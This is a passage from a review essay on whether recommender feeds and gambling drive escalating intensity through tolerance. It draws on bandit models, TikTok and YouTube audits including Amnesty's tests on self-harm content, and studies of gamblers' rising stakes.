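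A greedy system can do badly when its options are unequal. *A Last Switch Dependent Analysis of Satiation and Seasonality in Bandits* (Laforgue, Clerici and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two options. The first gives a reward of 1 after a rest but almost nothing if the system has just used it, and the second always gives 0. If "almost nothing" is 0.01, the greedy system always picks the first option, since 0.01 is more than 0, and collects 1.99 over 100 rounds. A system that alternates between the two collects 50. The second option serves as a pause, and only a system that looks at least two rounds ahead would choose it.

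Dean and Morgenstern describe boredom as a negative feedback loop and contrast it with the positive loop in their own model. Both loops could affect the same person. Someone may grow fonder of cooking programs over a year and still be tired of them by the end of an evening. A system that learned mainly from behavior within an evening would vary the programs it offered, while one that learned from the whole year might focus on cooking.

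Rebounding bandits give each option its own satiation level, so watching one video doesn't dull the user's response to another. This is a limitation for studying escalation, because tolerance to one thrill may carry over to similar ones, as Solomon and Corbit suggested. If it does, a new video of the same kind gives the user little rest. In the example above, two videos that shared a satiation level would earn 43.9 whether or not the system alternated them. A stronger video that started at 12 and wore out at the same rate would earn 55.9, roughly what rotation earned when the videos had separate satiation levels.

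### Users who withdraw

People can also respond by using the system less. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models users who notice the influence of recommendations and sometimes decline to click. When they don't click, their opinion moves back toward its starting point.

Suppose someone starts at −1, firmly against a proposal, and the platform always recommends content at +1. After each click, their new opinion is 30% their original opinion, 30% their current one and 40% the recommendation. A user who always clicks ends up at about 0.14, slightly in favor. One who clicks for shorter and shorter periods eventually stops and returns to −1. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh also consider an adaptive policy, in which the user cuts back only after drifting further than they will tolerate. This keeps the opinion within that limit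 and allows some continued use.

The platform in this model earns only from clicks, so it loses money when users withdraw. A system that optimized for the long term and could predict withdrawal would have a reason to hold back. The proofs do not cover such a system, because the platform in them repeats the same recommendation whatever the user does.

The model also relies on the optimistic assumptions that users monitor their own drift accurately and can stop easily. If opponent processes are at work, a person who stops feels worse for a time, which would draw them back to the platform. The people with the most tolerance would then be the least likely to stop.

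### Why a penalty for harm may change nothing

Subtracting a penalty for harm from the system's objective, as a designer worried about escalation might do, may have no effect. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024) describes such a case. The recommender never shows harmful items, and harm occurs only when a user rejects everything on offer and finds something harmful elsewhere.

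Let *p* be the chance that the user clicks on a recommendation, and *h* the chance that something the user finds independently is harmful. The probability of harm is then (1 − *p*)*h*. Suppose *h* is 0.2 and the designer weights harm a hundred times as heavily as clicks. The system maximizes:

*p* − 100 × 0.2 × (1 − *p*) = 21*p* − 20

This is highest when *p* is highest, so the best policy is to recommend whatever gets the most clicks, as it was without the penalty. The same holds for any weight as long as *h* is fixed, because the system can prevent harm only by keeping the user's attention.

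Once tastes can change, *h* is no longer fixed. A video may get a click today and leave the user more interested in harmful material next month, so the policy that gets the most clicks may not be the one that does the least harm. A designer might alternate between choosing the best policy for the user's current taste and working out how that policy would change the taste. Chee and colleagues proved that this method can do arbitrarily badly, because each choice of policy treats taste as fixed and the penalty drops out of the calculation.

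Their alternative jointly calculates how recommendations affect taste and clicks. They tested it in simulations with real film ratings, counting a film as harmful if its parental guide rated it "severe" in any category. For action films, the alternative lowered the probability of harm to 5.5%, from 7.1% under a policy that assumed fixed tastes, and raised the click rate from 77.8% to 81.0%. It is encouraging that harm fell while clicks rose, but the users' behavior was simulated.

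The result applies to harm that happens outside the platform. If the feed itself shows harmful items, a penalty would lower those items in the ranking even if users' tastes were fixed, but it would not catch harmless-looking items that build a taste for harmful ones.

### Testing the models against people

These models disagree mainly because they start from different assumptions about people. Curmei and colleagues propose a four-step method for choosing those assumptions. The modeler names a psychological effect and reviews the evidence for it, writes it as an equation, simulates the equation, and compares the resulting predictions with data from a deployed system. The researchers carried out the first three steps for mere exposure, hedonic adaptation and operant conditioning. Under operant conditioning, people move toward content that turns out better than they expected and away from content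 that turns out worse.

The simulations of operant conditioning are the most relevant to tolerance. A greedy system found something the simulated user liked and repeated it. The user's expectations rose until the content no longer exceeded them. A slight disappointment then set off a decline until the user lost interest, and the cycle began again with something else. To keep exceeding expectations, the system would have needed ever better content, which resembles tolerance. Curmei and colleagues knew of no psychological evidence for such cycles in consumption, and treat them as a possible fault in their equation.

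They apply the same standard to other people's models. They consider unlimited interest in one type of content implausible, and all three of their own equations keep preferences within bounds. They object that in the amplification model the system's estimate directly changes the user's true taste, which may get the causes wrong. They also say that Carroll and colleagues borrowed a theory of how people choose their preferences without discussing whether it applies to recommendations. These criticisms seem right, and they weaken the case for runaway escalation more than the case for a high plateau.

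Curmei and colleagues did not carry out the last step, the comparison with data from a deployed system. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) provides such data, although for a different purpose, from a field experiment on a large Chinese short-video platform. For about a week in spring 2022, the platform ran a campaign of short videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to bed. For a random tenth of users, it raised the ranking of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. until one had appeared in the user's feed. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

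The campaign raised late-night use by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and use remained higher for weeks after it ended. Luo and colleagues think the recommender had underestimated some people's interest in celebrities because it had rarely shown them such content. The reminders supplied evidence of that interest, and the system then recommended more celebrity content.

Random assignment makes the evidence for the rise convincing. The explanation is less certain, but it fits the fact that the effect outlasted the campaign. If the explanation is right, the system increased a user's dose by learning a taste the user already had, and it could do so without the user's response fading.

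### When escalation beats rotation

A system can escalate only if its catalogue contains stronger versions of what the user already likes. A music service can offer a listener thousands of other songs, but few are simply stronger versions of the last one. When a catalogue runs clearly from mild to extreme, the system can move along it in small steps, and each item can prepare the user for the next.

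Rotation works only if the system has something different to offer that the user likes just as much. In the earlier example, two alternating options were enough because the user tired of each separately and liked both equally. A person with a single strong interest may have no good second option, and then a stronger item is the easiest way to win back their attention.

Slow recovery also makes rotation less effective. With γ at 0.5, alternating two options removes two-thirds of the satiation that repetition would cause. At 0.9, repetition causes much more satiation, and alternating removes only about half of it. To keep satiation as low as two options keep it at 0.5, the system would have to rotate among about 13. Slow recovery should make a long-horizon system more cautious about intensity, as the calculation with *k* showed, but only if its horizon covers the recovery and its reward falls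 when the felt effect does.

That last condition often fails because many engagement measures don't capture regret. Someone who watches for two hours and wishes they had stopped after one counts the same as someone who enjoyed both hours. If tolerance leads people to watch longer in search of the old feeling, their increased viewing time looks like an improvement even though they are enjoying it less. Retention is a better measure because it reflects people who leave, but it misses those who stay and regret it. Measures of variety can mislead too. In one simulation by Curmei and colleagues, a recommender that deliberately kept shifting users' tastes scored higher than a standard one on both engagement and diversity. To detect regret, a company would have to ask users, some time after the session, whether they were glad to have seen what they saw.

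## Do social media and video feeds become more intense over time?

When an account shows interest in a theme, TikTok's feed can fill with it within an hour or two. It is much less clear whether the videos become more extreme, because most researchers have counted videos on a theme without rating how extreme they are. The evidence comes largely from sock-puppet audits, in which researchers run scripted artificial accounts and record what the feed recommends. These accounts don't develop tolerance, so the audits can show how a feed responds to steady interest but not to rising tolerance.

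### Fifteen days on TikTok

In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) set up 68 accounts in the United States and followed them for up to 15 days. They gave each account an interest in flat-earth theory, vaccination, climate change or US politics, and all but four accounts also took a side. Cooking served as a neutral fifth topic.

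Each account first searched for its topic and watched 25 matching videos to the end, liking and bookmarking each one. After a day's pause, it scrolled for about an hour a day through the For You feed, TikTok's main stream of recommendations. A language model, GPT-4.1, judged from each video's description and soundtrack whether it suited the account. The account watched, liked and bookmarked suitable videos and skipped the others after a second or two. In all, the accounts came across more than 80,000 different videos.

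Half of the 64 one-sided accounts also watched 25 cooking videos at the start. Videos about cooking or the polarizing topic quickly rose to about 70% of their feeds, but almost all of these were about cooking. After three days, the accounts searched for and watched another 25 videos on the polarizing topic, but this had little effect on their feeds afterward.

The other 32 accounts started with only the polarizing topic, though they still watched and liked any cooking videos the feed offered. Their results differed greatly by topic.

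| Topic | Videos on the topic (eight accounts, 15 days) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| US politics | 5,117 | Rose within about a day, then stayed roughly steady |
| Flat earth | 735 | Rose at first, but cooking overtook it after five days |
| Vaccination | 126 | A few at the start, then almost none |
| Climate change | 6 | Almost none throughout |

The US politics accounts each saw about 43 political videos a day. Relevant videos soon made up 60 to 80% of their feeds and stayed at that level, apart from two dips to about 20% near the end of the third and sixth days, when the system was apparently testing other material. Cooking accounted for about a quarter of the videos. This is the pattern to expect from a system that learns a fixed taste.

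The fading of the vaccine and climate videos is harder to explain. Pecher and colleagues see signs that TikTok suppresses these topics. They point out that the leading hashtags for vaccines and US politics are both very popular, so popularity alone cannot explain the difference. But the accounts' own behavior probably contributed, because they liked cooking videos as readily as vaccine videos. Once the feed offered more cooking, their likes gave TikTok more evidence of an interest in cooking. No account watched only vaccine videos, so we don't know what TikTok would have shown one that did.

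The researchers also looked for drift in stance. Accounts that started on one side of US politics mostly received videos from that side, with occasional ones from the other, and the balance did not shift over the 15 days. Accounts that started with pro-flat-earth videos also showed no drift.

The remaining four accounts watched videos from both sides of US politics for nine days in January 2026. Their feeds leaned heavily toward videos that opposed the right, and the lean grew slightly, from about −0.7 to −0.8 on a scale where −1 means that every political video opposes the right. If the scale is a simple difference between two shares, the share of political videos opposing the right rose from about 85% to 90%. Pecher and colleagues caution that events in the United States at the time may explain this. Some of the audits they review from around the 2024 election found a lean to the right,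 so the direction may depend more on the news than on a fixed tendency of the algorithm.

The audit also measured stance rather than intensity, so it would have missed the political videos becoming angrier over the two weeks. A calm criticism of a tax cut and a furious rant about the people who voted for it would both count as opposing the right. TikTok may treat new accounts differently from established ones, for example by showing them more varied material. Few real users like and bookmark every suitable video.

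### How quickly a feed concentrates

Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the early rise more closely in *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*. In the summer of 2024, they ran 42 bots, each assigned an interest in gaming, food or both. Each bot watched roughly 3,000 videos over about a week. When a video matched its assigned interest, the bot liked it, watched it again and followed its creator. The share of matching videos jumped after an average of 66 videos for gaming, 140 for food and 93 for the combination. In most runs, the jump came within 200 videos, or about an hour and a half of viewing. Over the whole run, matching videos made up 52% of the feed for food and 67% for both gaming and the combination.

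About a third of the feed stayed off-topic even for the gaming bots. A gaming video was almost as likely to follow an unrelated video (67%) as another gaming video (68%), which suggests that the feed mixed in gaming at a fairly constant rate. These two figures come from a model that assumes the pattern has stopped changing, so they cannot show that the share of gaming videos had leveled off. Baumann and colleagues leave open whether amplification would plateau, keep rising or oscillate in a longer experiment. The later results for US politics are evidence of a plateau, though only for one topic over two weeks.

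Matching videos also tended to be longer. This made no difference to bots that watched a set number of videos, but a person who did the same would spend more time on the app as the feed adapted to their taste, which would raise their dose even if they had developed no tolerance.

Amnesty International's *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025) describes a similar experiment with distressing content instead of fairly harmless interests like gaming and food. In July and August 2025, a researcher operated three French accounts, registered as 13-year-olds, for three to four hours each. The researcher watched every video about sadness or mental health twice and skipped the rest. All three accounts received sad videos in the first five minutes, before the researcher had signaled any interest. Within 20 minutes, their feeds consisted almost entirely of mental health videos, and up to half of the videos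 were sad or depressive. Two accounts received videos expressing suicidal thoughts within 45 minutes, and the third received them within three hours. These videos became more frequent in the third and fourth hours, and two accounts received some that mentioned suicide methods.

Amnesty International had already found a similarly fast change in its 2023 research. Between 3 and 20 minutes into its manual tests, more than half of the feed was about mental health struggles.

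### From sad videos to suicidal ones

A feed can appear to escalate from sad videos to suicidal ones just because a larger share of its videos are sad, even if the average sad video is no more extreme than before. Suppose one in twenty sad videos expresses suicidal thoughts. If 5% of the feed is sad, a viewer sees a suicidal video about once in 400 videos. If half of the feed is sad, the viewer sees one about once in 40, or ten times as often.

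This probably doesn't fully explain what happened with Amnesty's accounts. Their feeds had filled with mental health videos within 20 minutes, but suicidal videos became more frequent hours later, so the mix of mental health videos probably did become more extreme. But the researcher also watched the suicidal videos twice, so TikTok may have been learning a more specific preference. Comparison accounts that watched sad videos but skipped suicidal ones would have helped test this.

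Amnesty's automated tests checked part of this on more accounts. Ten accounts each replayed between about 150 and 390 videos from the watch history of one of the manual accounts. The researchers then collected at least 201 recommendations for each, without sending TikTok any further signals. When sad videos that the account had watched made up 4.9% of the history, almost 13% of the recommendations were sad. When they made up 7.6%, 16% were. The share of sad recommendations was therefore about 2.6 times the share in the history at the lower rate and 2.1 times at the higher one. This may indicate leveling off, but two points are far too few to establish it.

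Watching self-harm videos led the feed to recommend more of them, but it amplified them less than sad videos. If TikTok favored stronger content within a theme, we would expect it to amplify self-harm videos more. But these accounts had stopped responding by the time the researchers collected the recommendations, so the test could not have reproduced an escalation that depends on hours of continued watching.

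TikTok did not comment before Amnesty published its findings. Amnesty International's *TikTok fails to address risks to children and young people's mental health* reports that when the organization asked TikTok earlier in 2025 what had changed since its 2023 research, the company listed well-being measures, most of which already existed in 2023. In Northeastern University's *TikTok still delivering self-harm and suicidal content in France, Northeastern research finds*, a TikTok spokesperson said that Amnesty had designed the new experiment to reach a predetermined result, with no regard for how real people use the app, and that 95% of what the bots saw had nothing to do with self-harm.

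The 95% figure is compatible with Amnesty's results, because it leaves out videos that were sad or depressive without mentioning self-harm. Sad and self-harm videos together reached 21.4% of recommendations in the automated tests. The figure also concerns the bots, whereas the manual accounts showed the strongest concentration. TikTok's point about real people is fairer. Few teenagers skip everything except sad videos, and Amnesty International does not claim that its accounts were fully representative. The dispute has since reached regulators: in November 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had done too little about such "rabbit holes", a finding that TikTok disputes, as Amnesty's researcher reports in Dittmer (2026), *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*

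### Accounts registered as minors

Several other audits compare the content that platforms show accounts of different ages. Their main purpose was to find failures of child protection, but some of their results are relevant to escalation.

Eltaher, Miralles-Pechuán and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting Young Users on Social Media*, graded harmful videos as low, medium or high in severity, which is close to a measure of intensity. They reviewed 3,000 videos that TikTok, YouTube and Instagram showed to accounts registered as 13 or 18 years old. During passive scrolling, 15% of the videos YouTube showed the younger accounts were harmful, compared with about 8% for the older ones. On TikTok, the figures were about 8% and 6%. Nearly all the harmful videos were low severity, such as jokes about sensitive subjects.

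The severity grades cover whole sessions, so they do not show whether videos became more severe as a session went on. The accounts also watched each English-language video for about 20 seconds and never liked or rewatched anything, which gave the feeds little to adapt to. Some accounts did search between rounds of scrolling. After searches for riskier words, such as "fasting", the share of harmful videos in the younger YouTube account's feed was somewhat higher, but it fell on TikTok. Neither change is large enough to support a general conclusion.

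Xue, Corso and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok*, found almost no difference in how much harmful content younger and older accounts saw. They ran 20 Italian accounts through 88 videos a day for four days, with half registered as 13-year-olds and half as just over 18. A language model rated fewer than 10% of the videos as harmful in both groups, although two of the younger accounts reached 14% and 25%. When accounts searched for risky terms, about 28% of the results were harmful for both ages. These figures are rough because the model read only the videos' descriptions. In a check, human reviewers judged only 59% of the videos it flagged to be harmful.

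*Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (Saffari and Pierri, 2026) tested whether searching for harmful content changes the feed afterwards. Accounts in France, Italy and Sweden, with stated ages of 13, 16, 19 or 40, scrolled, searched for terms related to seven kinds of harm, and scrolled again. An AI model rated 35 to 56% of the search results as harmful, compared with 9 to 44% of the feed before the search. After the search, the harmful share of the feed returned to within a few percentage points of its earlier level, and this held throughout the five days of the test.

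So a burst of harmful content did not make the feed escalate. But the accounts paused for no more than a second between scrolls, which gave TikTok little evidence of interest in that content. Amnesty's researcher, who watched videos twice, got a very different result, most likely because the feed responds much more to signs of interest, such as watch time, than to what has appeared on the screen.

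### The dispute over YouTube

In the late 2010s, journalists and campaigners worried that YouTube led viewers step by step from mild political videos to extreme ones. Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, looked for this progression in 72 million comments on about 331,000 videos. They sorted political channels into three increasingly extreme communities: the "Intellectual Dark Web", the "Alt-lite" and the white-supremacist "Alt-right". Year after year, people who had commented only on the milder channels began to comment on Alt-right ones, and these people came to make up a significant fraction of the commenters there.

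This is evidence that some real people moved toward more extreme content, but the comments do not show why. The researchers also examined more than two million recommendations collected without personalization. They could reach alt-right videos from the milder communities only through YouTube's channel recommendations, not its video recommendations.

In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023), Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues tried to separate the recommender's influence from the viewer's own choices. They used the viewing histories of 125 people, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right content. For each person, four bots watched the same 60 videos from that person's history. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in the history, while the other three followed YouTube's recommendations using simple rules, such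 as always taking the top suggestion.

On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real person had chosen, and the difference was largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. This difference hardly changed over the 60 videos. In a second experiment, bots switched from far-right to moderate videos, and far-right recommendations nearly disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos. They remained longer on the homepage, especially for bots with a long history of far-right videos.

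These results are compatible with the earlier finding that commenters migrated to extreme channels. People may have moved there by choice, or because friends or other websites led them there. YouTube also changed its algorithm substantially in 2019, so the two studies examined different systems. Still, the later experiment is much better evidence about the algorithm's effect, because it compares what each viewer watched with what would have happened under the recommender alone.

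Findings on Shorts, YouTube's short-video format, conflict. Pecher and colleagues cite an experiment by Cakmak, Agarwal and Poudel in which recommendations quickly moved from political subjects to entertainment. Eltaher and colleagues cite an Australian experiment in which accounts received increasingly radical videos, with the strongest escalation on Shorts. The Australian accounts had liked and followed extreme influencers as well as mainstream ones, so the escalation may reflect the feed gradually matching the preferences researchers had given the accounts.

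### Share, extremity and time

Most of the increases in these experiments were in how much of the feed a theme took up. The bot experiments could not detect a rise in time spent, because the researchers set how long the accounts watched.

| Study | Share of a theme | Extremity of items | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pecher and colleagues | Rose quickly, then held steady for US politics | Stance only | Fixed |
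| Baumann and colleagues | Rose, usually within 200 videos | Not graded | Fixed |
| Amnesty International, manual accounts | Rose to nearly the whole feed | Probably rose within the theme | Fixed |
| Eltaher and colleagues | No consistent rise | Mostly low, with no trend over time reported | Fixed |
| Xue and colleagues | Higher in searches than in the feed | Not graded | Fixed |
| Saffari and Pierri | Higher in searches, then back to the earlier level | Not graded | Fixed |
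| Horta Ribeiro and colleagues | Commenters spread to Alt-right channels | Rose for some commenters, judged by channel | Not measured |
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues | Far-right recommendations faded after a switch | No rise under recommendations, judged by channel | Fixed |

The two YouTube studies measured extremity by channel. Neither would have detected a channel's videos becoming more extreme over the years, or a viewer moving from a channel's mildest videos to its harshest.

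### Do users' responses fade, and do feeds react?

None of these studies tests the link that tolerance-following requires, between a user's fading response and stronger content from the feed.

The bots could not test for tolerance-following because they responded to the thousandth matching video exactly as they had to the first. A feed that escalates only when a user's response drops would not have escalated for them, so the steady level for US politics does not count against tolerance-following. The bots could still have exposed a different kind of escalation, in which a feed has learned from its other users that stronger videos do better and serves them to everyone with the same interest. Detecting that would have required grading the strength of the videos.

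The best long-term evidence from real people concerns YouTube. Hosseinmardi and colleagues summarize panel studies that tracked users' viewing over many months. On average, users did not consume more radical content over time or during longer sessions, and their consumption of it closely matched what they consumed elsewhere on the web. This is fairly strong evidence against a general rise in political extremity, but weaker evidence against tolerance, because a minority's viewing could escalate without noticeably changing the average, and people who lose interest could switch to something else.

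Evidence on whether viewers' reactions fade is even thinner. Eltaher and colleagues worry that a steady supply of mildly harmful videos could desensitize minors, but they call the idea "underexplored" and did not test it. Amnesty International commissioned a poll of 1,000 French people aged 13 to 25 in 2024, and 58% said that disturbing content affected them, for example by making them uncomfortable or sad. Many young users therefore still react to such content, but a single poll cannot show whether they react less than they used to. More than eight in ten also said that they spent too much time on social media, which could be partly due to tolerance, but also to habit, boredom or a feed that is good at finding what people like.

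One of Amnesty's interviews suggests the opposite of habituation. Maëlle, who was 18, had joined TikTok for fun while other pupils were bullying her. A song about the singer's dark moments kept appearing in her feed, and she gradually became interested in the lyrics, which touched her. Her response grew with repetition, which is closer to sensitization. A feed that learned from her behavior would have shown her more sad content because it was affecting her more. One person's recollection cannot establish how common this is, but it shows why a rise in dark content is by itself poor evidence of tolerance.

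A direct test would have to follow real users. Researchers could show them videos of known strength over several weeks, measure whether their reactions weakened, and check whether those reactions recovered after a break. They would also need the platform's records to find out whether it chose stronger videos after weak reactions than after strong ones.

### Pornography

Tolerance seems more likely to develop with pornography than with political video, because viewers seek a specific feeling and the material ranges from mild to extreme. None of the TikTok and YouTube audits covers pornography, and their results are a poor guide to it. On many sites, viewers also find material by searching, so any escalation might come mostly from the user rather than the recommender.

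Heavy users may watch more extreme material without having developed a tolerance. People with extreme tastes may simply watch more, or may take time to discover what they already liked. Others may want variety and come across more extreme material while looking for it. To show tolerance, a study would have to follow the same people as their viewing changed and check whether milder material satisfied them again after a break.

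The closest evidence from a feed is the Facebook experiment by Kalimeris and colleagues. When Facebook showed users less borderline nudity, they interacted slightly more. If they had depended on it as opponent-process theory describes, they should have been dissatisfied, at least for a while. The result is mild evidence against strong tolerance in this group, though borderline nudity is much weaker than pornography, and Facebook could not see whether users went elsewhere for more.

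## Do gamblers develop tolerance, and does game design push stakes up?

Tolerance should be easier to study in gambling than in video feeds, because every bet has an exact size. Many problem gamblers raise their bets, but researchers disagree about whether they do so because the old bets no longer excite them. Most of those who have told researchers why they bet more gave other reasons. The gambler usually chooses the stake, so any increase to match rising tolerance is more likely to come from the player than from the machine's design.

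### The diagnostic criterion

DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, classes gambling disorder as an addiction and requires a person to meet at least four of nine criteria. One criterion is tolerance, which means having to bet "increasing amounts of money in order to achieve the desired excitement" (Catania and Griffiths, 2021, *Applying the DSM-5 Criteria for Gambling Disorder to Online Gambling*). The Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI), a nine-question screening survey, has a similar item on whether people have "needed to gamble with larger amounts of money to get the same excitement" (Auer, Ricijas and colleagues, 2023, *Development of the Online Problem Gaming Behavior Index*).

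The PGSI question covers tolerance in the strict sense because it refers to the "same" excitement, but a gambler who simply wants more excitement than before could also answer yes to the DSM-5 wording, which refers to "desired" excitement. Neither question covers whether small bets become exciting again after a break.

The criterion comes from the rules for diagnosing drug dependence. In *Withdrawal and tolerance phenomenon in problem gambling*, Blaszczynski, Walker and Sharpe trace it to a 1991 paper by Lesieur and Rosenthal, who treated larger bets as the counterpart of larger doses. Blaszczynski and his colleagues object that the 1991 paper gave no evidence that gamblers raise their bets to keep up their excitement. The World Health Organization, however, left tolerance out of the gambling criteria in the tenth edition of its own manual, ICD-10, as *A critical review of "Internet addiction"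 criteria with suggestions for the future* notes.

### Why gamblers say they raise their bets

Blaszczynski and colleagues (2008) surveyed 63 people in treatment in Australia. Nineteen had a gambling problem, 25 were dependent on alcohol, and 19 had both. For most of the gamblers, the main problem was slot machines.

When Blaszczynski and colleagues asked gamblers the DSM question about tolerance, 19 of the 29 who answered said they needed to raise their bets to reach the excitement they wanted. But when the researchers asked why they raised their bets, about 70% said they were hoping for a bigger win or a change of luck. Only 7 of the 38 gamblers said they did it for pure excitement or to keep their buzz. The researchers suggest that the DSM criterion mostly detects mistaken beliefs about winning, and so may overestimate tolerance.

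The mismatch is good evidence that a "yes" to the DSM question does not establish tolerance, but weaker evidence that these gamblers had none, because the two reasons overlap. The chance of a large prize may be what makes a bet exciting for someone who gambles for money. A player who used to enjoy the chance of winning $50, and now feels nothing unless the prize is $500, has developed tolerance but could truthfully say they bet more to win more. The sample was also small, and several of the treatment centers that had agreed to hand out questionnaires returned none.

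Similar proportions of gamblers and drinkers said that the same amount no longer had the same effect, but drinkers were significantly more likely to report needing more. Withdrawal symptoms were about equally severe in both groups. In opponent-process theory, severe withdrawal suggests that the opposing reaction has grown, which would also produce tolerance. However, people who stop gambling may feel anxious and sleep badly because they are in debt and hiding it. Blaszczynski and colleagues review an earlier study of 16 problem gamblers and 16 problem drinkers that attributed the gamblers' symptoms to losses, shortage of money and secrecy.

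The researchers had planned a more direct test, in which 40 regular gamblers would record their largest bet and level of excitement every ten minutes while they played, but only three people responded.

### Other reasons for a rising stake

A gambler chasing losses raises the stake to get back to even. Someone who is $100 down can recover it by winning one $100 bet at even odds, but with $5 bets they would need 20 more wins than losses. If they lose the $100 bet, they are $200 down and would have to bet $200 to recover it all in one win. The stakes would rise even if every bet were as exciting as the first.

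Players may also bet more because they have more to bet with. *Impact of Wagering Inducements on the Gambling Behaviors, Cognitions, and Emotions* reports a randomized trial in which people who received an inducement worth €100 wagered twice as much as a control group. Tolerance cannot explain the difference, because the inducements were assigned at random. The trial found no clear effect for smaller amounts, although it may have had too few participants to detect one.

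A third possibility is that gamblers become more confident as they play. Blaszczynski and colleagues describe a study by Ladouceur in which 15 pathological gamblers and 15 others thought aloud while playing. The pathological gamblers tended to become more convinced that they would win, while the others became less convinced.

Lee (2023), in *Beyond the assessment score*, defends the idea of gambling tolerance but gives confidence a role in it. Lee interviewed 23 people seeking help for gambling disorder and concluded that tolerance is a way of coping with reduced pleasure. Larger or riskier bets could make up for some of the lost pleasure. Lee links the reduced pleasure to expecting to win and to inflated confidence, perhaps because a win means less to someone who already expected it. Curmei and colleagues' simulated users lost interest in much the same way, once their expectations matched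 the content.

If Lee is right, confidence and tolerance are not always competing explanations. A gambler could need larger bets to feel the same pleasure without any drug-like change in the brain, and correcting their beliefs about winning might reduce that need. The evidence, 23 people's accounts of their own experience, supports this idea but does not establish it.

These explanations predict that stakes will rise at different times. Chasing should raise stakes after losses, and a larger bankroll should raise them after wins or payday. Tolerance should raise them gradually regardless of recent results, and a few weeks without gambling should make the old stakes exciting again. Researchers could use enforced breaks in play to test this, if the breaks were long enough and they measured how excited gamblers were when they returned.

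### Do experienced gamblers react less?

If gamblers develop tolerance as drug users do, a given bet should provoke a weaker reaction in someone who has gambled for years, and a larger bet should help restore that reaction. The second prediction has some support. In *Electrodermal activity reliably captures physiological differences between wins and losses during gambling*, Lole, Gonsalvez and colleagues measured skin conductance, which rises with slight sweating and so indicates arousal, in 23 healthy players. Large wins produced a stronger response than small ones.

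The claim that gamblers develop tolerance is more doubtful than the claim that game design pushes stakes up. Diskin and Hodgins, in *Psychophysiological and Subjective Arousal during Gambling*, compared 30 pathological gamblers with 34 others on video lottery machines. Heart rate, muscle activity and skin conductance rose significantly in both groups. According to *Autonomic responses during Gambling*, earlier studies consistently found that problem gamblers were more aroused during play than non-gamblers. *High Recreational Gamblers Show Increased Stimulatory Effects* reports a stronger stimulant effect in people who gamble a lot for recreation, although they did not differ significantly in how much they liked the experience or wanted more. A stronger reaction in frequent players looks more like sensitization than tolerance.

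In *Problem gamblers are hyposensitive to wins* (Lole, Gonsalvez and colleagues, 2014), 15 problem gamblers and 15 other gamblers played slot machines with their own money. The problem gamblers' skin responses to wins were significantly weaker. This is consistent with tolerance, but the problem gamblers may have responded weakly to wins before they started gambling, and the researchers suggest that the weak response could be a biological marker for problem gambling.

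These findings are compatible because arousal over a whole session includes anticipation and the fear of losing money. A problem gambler could be more agitated while playing and still get less from winning, which would be a reason to raise the stakes. But all of these studies compared different people, and testing for tolerance requires comparing the same people before and after years of gambling.

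An experiment by Griffiths in 1993, which Blaszczynski and colleagues describe as one of the only attempts to measure gambling tolerance objectively, had the same limitation. The heart rates of 30 teenage boys rose by 22 beats per minute during play, whether or not they played fruit machines regularly. Afterwards, only the regular players' heart rates fell significantly, which Griffiths suggested might be a sign of tolerance. This matches half of what Solomon and Corbit reported in dogs, because the regular players had the larger drop afterwards but their first reaction was as strong as the occasional players'. Blaszczynski and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that the occasional players stayed excited for longer because the machines were still new to them.

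### What account records show about spending over time

Online operators record every bet, so researchers with access to these records do not have to rely on gamblers' memories. Delfabbro, Parke and Catania (2023), in *Behavioural Tracking and Profiling Studies Involving Objective Data Derived from Online Operators*, cite studies in which self-reports underestimated people's losses by more than half.

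Challet-Bouju, Hardouin and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Early Gambling Behavior Using Indicators from Online Lottery Gambling Tracking Data*, followed 1,152 new customers of the French national lottery's website for six months. They added up the money each person wagered in every 15-day period and used a statistical model to group people with similar trajectories. This produced seven groups, and the amount wagered did not trend upward in any of them.

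| Money wagered per 15 days | Share of customers | Change over six months |
|---|---|---|
| Under €2 | 23.4% | Stable |
| €4 to €12 | 26.4% | Stable |
| About €18 | 7.1% | Stable |
| Mostly €60 to €100 | 3.2% | Stable |
| Medium at first | 14.6% | Fell to near zero |
| High at first (two groups) | 25.3% | Fell to near zero |

About 60% of customers were in stable groups and 40% in declining ones. Each group's trajectory is an average, so some customers may have increased their spending but been too few to form their own group. A general tendency to escalate would have shown up, though, so this is fairly good evidence that most new online lottery customers do not escalate in their first six months. Lotteries are slow and relatively mild, so the result may not apply to slot machines or live sports betting.

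Catania and Griffiths found almost the opposite pattern in 982 British customers of Unibet, a betting and casino site, during their first three months. They looked for tolerance in the number of days a person played and the number of deposits. More than 80% of customers went from one active day in the first week to six in the last, and the weekly number of deposits rose fourfold on average.

Much of this difference probably comes from how the researchers chose their samples. Challet-Bouju and colleagues included people who tried the site and lost interest, whose spending fell to zero. Catania and Griffiths included only people who had been active for at least three weeks, and everyone in their sample was active on at least 21 days. Their customers played on 50 days on average, or nearly four days a week over the three months. Someone who played that often overall, but only once in the first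 week, must have played more often later. Such a person may have been trying out the site before moving their usual betting to it, in which case the rise in activity would not mean that they were gambling more.

Neither study measured the size of individual bets. A lottery customer who wagers €20 in a fortnight may have made ten €2 bets or one €20 bet, and a Unibet customer could deposit four times as often and still bet the same amount each time. The studies therefore track dose, while the diagnostic criterion is mainly about intensity, so they cannot be used to estimate what proportion of gamblers raise their stakes.

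### Does a rising stake predict harm?

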